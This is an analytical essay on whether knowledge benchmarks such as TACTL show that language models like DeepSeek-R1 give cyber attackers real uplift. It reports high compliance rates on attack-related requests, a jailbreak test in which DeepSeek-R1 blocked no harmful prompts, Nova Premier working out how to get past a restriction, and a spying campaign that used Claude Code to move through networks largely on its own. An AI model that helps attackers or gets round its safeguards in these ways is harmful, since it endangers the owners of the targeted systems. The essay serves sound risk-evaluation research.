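A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack unpatched browsers, and produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

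## Does a high knowledge score mean more help for attackers?

In their abstract, Kouremetis and colleagues report a "significant recent advancement in the risks" of people using AI to carry out realistic cyber attacks on a larger scale. DeepSeek-R1's score is the first evidence they give.

The trade press went further, with GBHackers calling DeepSeek-R1's proficiency "alarming". Cyber Security News quotes Kouremetis as warning that models like DeepSeek-R1 "could lower the barrier for APT-level attacks". An APT (advanced persistent threat) is a skilled, well-funded group, often working for a state. The quotation has no known source at MITRE, so it is weak evidence of what Kouremetis thinks.

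The score soon appeared in policy arguments too. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, uses it as evidence that open-weight models threaten to make sophisticated attacks easier. De Gregorio grants that multiple-choice tests have limitations, but argues that the knowledge "could be readily applied by users with offensive intent", although such tests can't show how readily. The paper's own proposal uses a different standard. It would control specific capabilities once a model shows, for example, consistent success at writing attacks on critical software flaws. DeepSeek-R1 completed only about a quarter of the tasks in CVE-Bench, so it probably wouldn't have met that standard.

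The MITRE team itself wrote that testing recall is not enough. A claim about risk based on the score also requires showing that the model's knowledge makes attackers more successful.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is a difference between two probabilities for the same attacker and the same task:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

TACTL doesn't measure uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker. Uplift depends heavily on who is asking, and the test involves no attacker. An expert doesn't need a model to explain Remote System Discovery, while a beginner might read a perfect explanation and still not know what to type. The test also has no baseline for what people can do without the model. ATT&CK is free to read online, so a patient person with a search engine could answer many of the questions, and the model would mostly save time. Finally, TACTL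 records only whether answers are correct, which doesn't show that an attacker could use them to compromise a network.

The baseline also includes the other models available to attackers. When DeepSeek-R1 came out, anyone could already use GPT-4o, which scored only a few points lower, or download Llama 3.1, which reportedly came close too. So most of any help this knowledge gives attackers was available before DeepSeek-R1. The score is better evidence that language models in general had learned a lot about hacking than that DeepSeek-R1 changed what attackers could do.

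Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and at OpenAI warned about such tests in 2024. *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models* reports that in a preliminary study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, did very well on a common exam for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. The researchers thought this showed little about whether a model could use its knowledge in the right order and make sensible trade-offs. They recommended testing models on textbook knowledge, self-contained practical problems, and broader goals in open-ended situations. OCCULT's three tests roughly follow that progression, but DeepSeek-R1's published score covers only textbook knowledge.

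OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity* reprints the group's 14 recommendations. One is to make clear whether a test evaluates capability or risk, because judging risk requires a threat model, an account of who would attack what, and how. OCCULT's use cases supply part of a threat model by describing how an attacker would work with the language model, but they don't describe which attackers would choose to do so or what they would gain.

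### Capability, adoption and impact

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), by Lukošiūtė and Swanda of the network company Cisco, develops this criticism most fully. The same objection applies to TACTL, although the paper is not about OCCULT.

Risk assessment asks what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong and gives a little evidence of how often, since attackers are more likely to use a model that works. Their choice also depends on whether the model cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, is easy to use and gets past existing defences. How bad it would be depends on which attackers adopt the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people who couldn't attack anyone before.

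Phishing is their main example. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, even though language models write fluent scam emails and ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A separate count by an industry group rose until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. So writing the emails was probably not what held scammers back. But these counts of attacks wouldn't show whether each email fooled more people, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that adoption may just be slow.

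One test of how useful a chatbot would be to someone in the middle of an attack used 100 open-ended requests based on ATT&CK techniques. In one, the user asks whether they can read data from a certain Linux system folder to search it for access keys. Each request has a neutral version, worded as a real attacker might word it, and a version that states the malicious purpose. Software checked the answers for expected phrases or ran the scripts the models wrote.

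The table shows how often three models complied and, in the last column, how often they answered the neutral requests correctly. For comparison, the researchers also used 40 cybercrime requests from HarmBench, a public collection of openly harmful requests.

| Model | Complied: HarmBench | Complied: purpose stated | Complied: neutral wording | Correct: neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
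| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The models helped with nearly every request, and the better two were right about half the time. Some answers marked wrong may be valid, because a check for particular phrases can miss a correct answer. The requests also leave out getting into a network and moving through it, which are hard to ask about without a specific target.

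Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk from this kind of help to be moderate. They thought the help speeds up known techniques a little, but that attackers still need some technical knowledge to use it and can't use it to attack on a much larger scale. They make a good case that a capability score doesn't establish how large the risk is, but their case that the risk was moderate is weaker because they didn't measure adoption or impact.

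### The case for testing knowledge anyway

Lukošiūtė and Swanda raise the main objection to their own position, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so it makes sense to test many of them and treat a rising score as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and have to choose what to test. This reply is stronger for tests that take researchers a lot of time than for a quiz, which software can give to a new model in minutes once the questions are written.

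A low score is some reassurance, because a model that doesn't know what Kerberoasting is will probably give poor advice about it. But the reassurance is limited, because an agent with internet access can look things up, and a model may score badly only because it refused to answer or the testers set it up poorly.

The critics also write that they would worry if an open-weight model without safety training got much higher accuracy on their 100 requests, because it might help novices more than the critics had expected. DeepSeek-R1 is a natural case to check because it came out at about the same time as their paper.

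DeepSeek-R1 is open-weight, and it comes close to meeting the condition on safety training. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave it 50 prompts from HarmBench, and Cisco reports that it failed to block any of them. The prompts covered six kinds of harm, including cybercrime, and Fortune (2025) describes them as common "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. People who have the weights can also train away any safeguards that remain.

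Nobody seems to have checked the condition on accuracy. TACTL isn't a good substitute, because it lists the right answer among the options. GPT-4o got 85.2% on TACTL, while GPT-4, an older model from the same company, got 52% on the open-ended requests. The models and subjects differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a model with a high TACTL score could easily be wrong on a large share of an attacker's actual questions. The 100 requests are public, so anyone could run DeepSeek-R1 on them.

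Weak safeguards may also help attackers less than they seem to. The three models in the table complied with at least 90% of the neutral requests, so a model with no safeguards could comply with few more. Weak safeguards would help more if an attacker doesn't know how to disguise a request, or wants the model to carry out a whole attack, where the purpose is hard to hide.

### Knowledge and action in Amazon's Nova Premier

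Developers deciding whether to release a model usually combine knowledge tests with other evidence. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) compared the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier did clearly better on a pool of public security questions, but no better on 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The researchers concluded that greater knowledge "did not translate into a higher capacity to execute real-world attacks".

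Their logs give some idea of why. In one easy task, Nova Premier recognised that a program was compressed with a common tool, unpacked it, ran it and read the flag. In another, it had to rebuild a damaged encryption key. It described a sensible method but never did the arithmetic, which suggests that the model knows more than it can do.

In a third task, though, Nova Premier had worked out how to get past a restriction when Amazon's content filters cut it off. Krishna and colleagues suggest that caution also explains several of the other unfinished attempts, although the logs would look much the same if the model simply couldn't finish. The flat score therefore partly reflects Amazon's safeguards, and an open-weight model that people can run without filters may not show the same gap. METR, which reviewed a different part of Amazon's assessment, recommended repeating some tests with the safeguards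 off.

Amazon's security staff also tried to get the model to help write malware that would escape detection and find unknown flaws in old versions of open-source software. They judged it to be below the company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability, and Amazon considered it safe to release. Amazon was assessing its own product, but it considered other evidence alongside the higher knowledge score. Even this fuller assessment relied on experts probing the model, which doesn't measure how much better attackers do with it.

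### A trial with human participants

In a study commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute, RAND directly measured how much AI models help people carry out cyberattacks (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked hacking challenges. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models such as GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the two groups otherwise differed only by chance, the difference in their success rates is an estimate of the uplift from AI access.

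The estimated effects of AI access on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with a technical background. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

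The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. With about 78 people in each group and a completion rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points either way. If half of the participants were novices, the margin for novices alone would be about 22 points, more than the 18 points the trial found. The results are compatible with anything from no uplift for novices to a large uplift.

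These results still fit badly with the idea that a lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. Leading models already got nearly everything right on general security quizzes, so participants with AI had a nearly perfect reference to consult, but most of them still couldn't complete a difficult attack. A knowledgeable model may well help a beginner get started, since novices benefited mostly on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this benefit "onboarding", a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

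DeepSeek-R1 was not in the trial. It is weaker than the models that were, as its Cybench score shows, so it might have helped participants less. But it would probably also have refused fewer requests. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down.

Months later, in April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models run commands themselves, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The human participants had had eight hours. On the hardest challenges, which almost nobody had solved, using Claude Code would raise the success rate of any novice able to install it by nearly 100 percentage points.

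This was not a second randomised trial, and the targets had no defenders. In one case a model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. But the change since the trial is much too large for these problems to explain. Knowledge of the kind that quizzes test can't explain much of it either, because quiz scores had little room left to rise. In April the model carried out the steps itself, whereas people in the trial had to act on its advice.

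### What attackers have used models for

LameHug, malware that got its commands from a language model, shows that a model may need little knowledge to be useful to attackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attackers sent it from a hijacked email account, and it used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The model has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-R1, and only had to turn short task descriptions into code. Russo, of the MITRE team, saw the malware as a pilot.

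OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* summarises findings by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model the groups used, but said that DeepSeek's were popular with hackers. The groups may have expanded for other reasons, so the doubling doesn't measure how much AI helped them.

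Anthropic has much more detailed records, though only of people who used its own models. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They listed the ATT&CK techniques that each account used AI for, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The most common use, in 69% of accounts, was developing tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement, but their risk scores were on average 10.5 points higher than those of the other accounts.

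The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk score. The correlation between the two was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The account holders behind a 2025 spying campaign got the maximum score of 100. They had used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts had used even more. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software around Claude Code that let it scan networks, steal credentials and move between systems largely by itself.

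These scores are Anthropic's own measure of how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The scoring also gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement, so the link between those activities and high risk is partly built in. The finding is about how many techniques an attacker uses, not how many a model knows about, so it is only indirect evidence about TACTL.

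It does suggest a problem with how the test adds up its results. TACTL counts every question equally, so a correct answer about a common preparatory step raises a model's score as much as one about moving through a network. ATT&CK also has no entry yet for an AI that links the stages of an attack together without human direction. A test organised by ATT&CK technique therefore has no category for this ability, which is what made the most dangerous case in Anthropic's records so dangerous.
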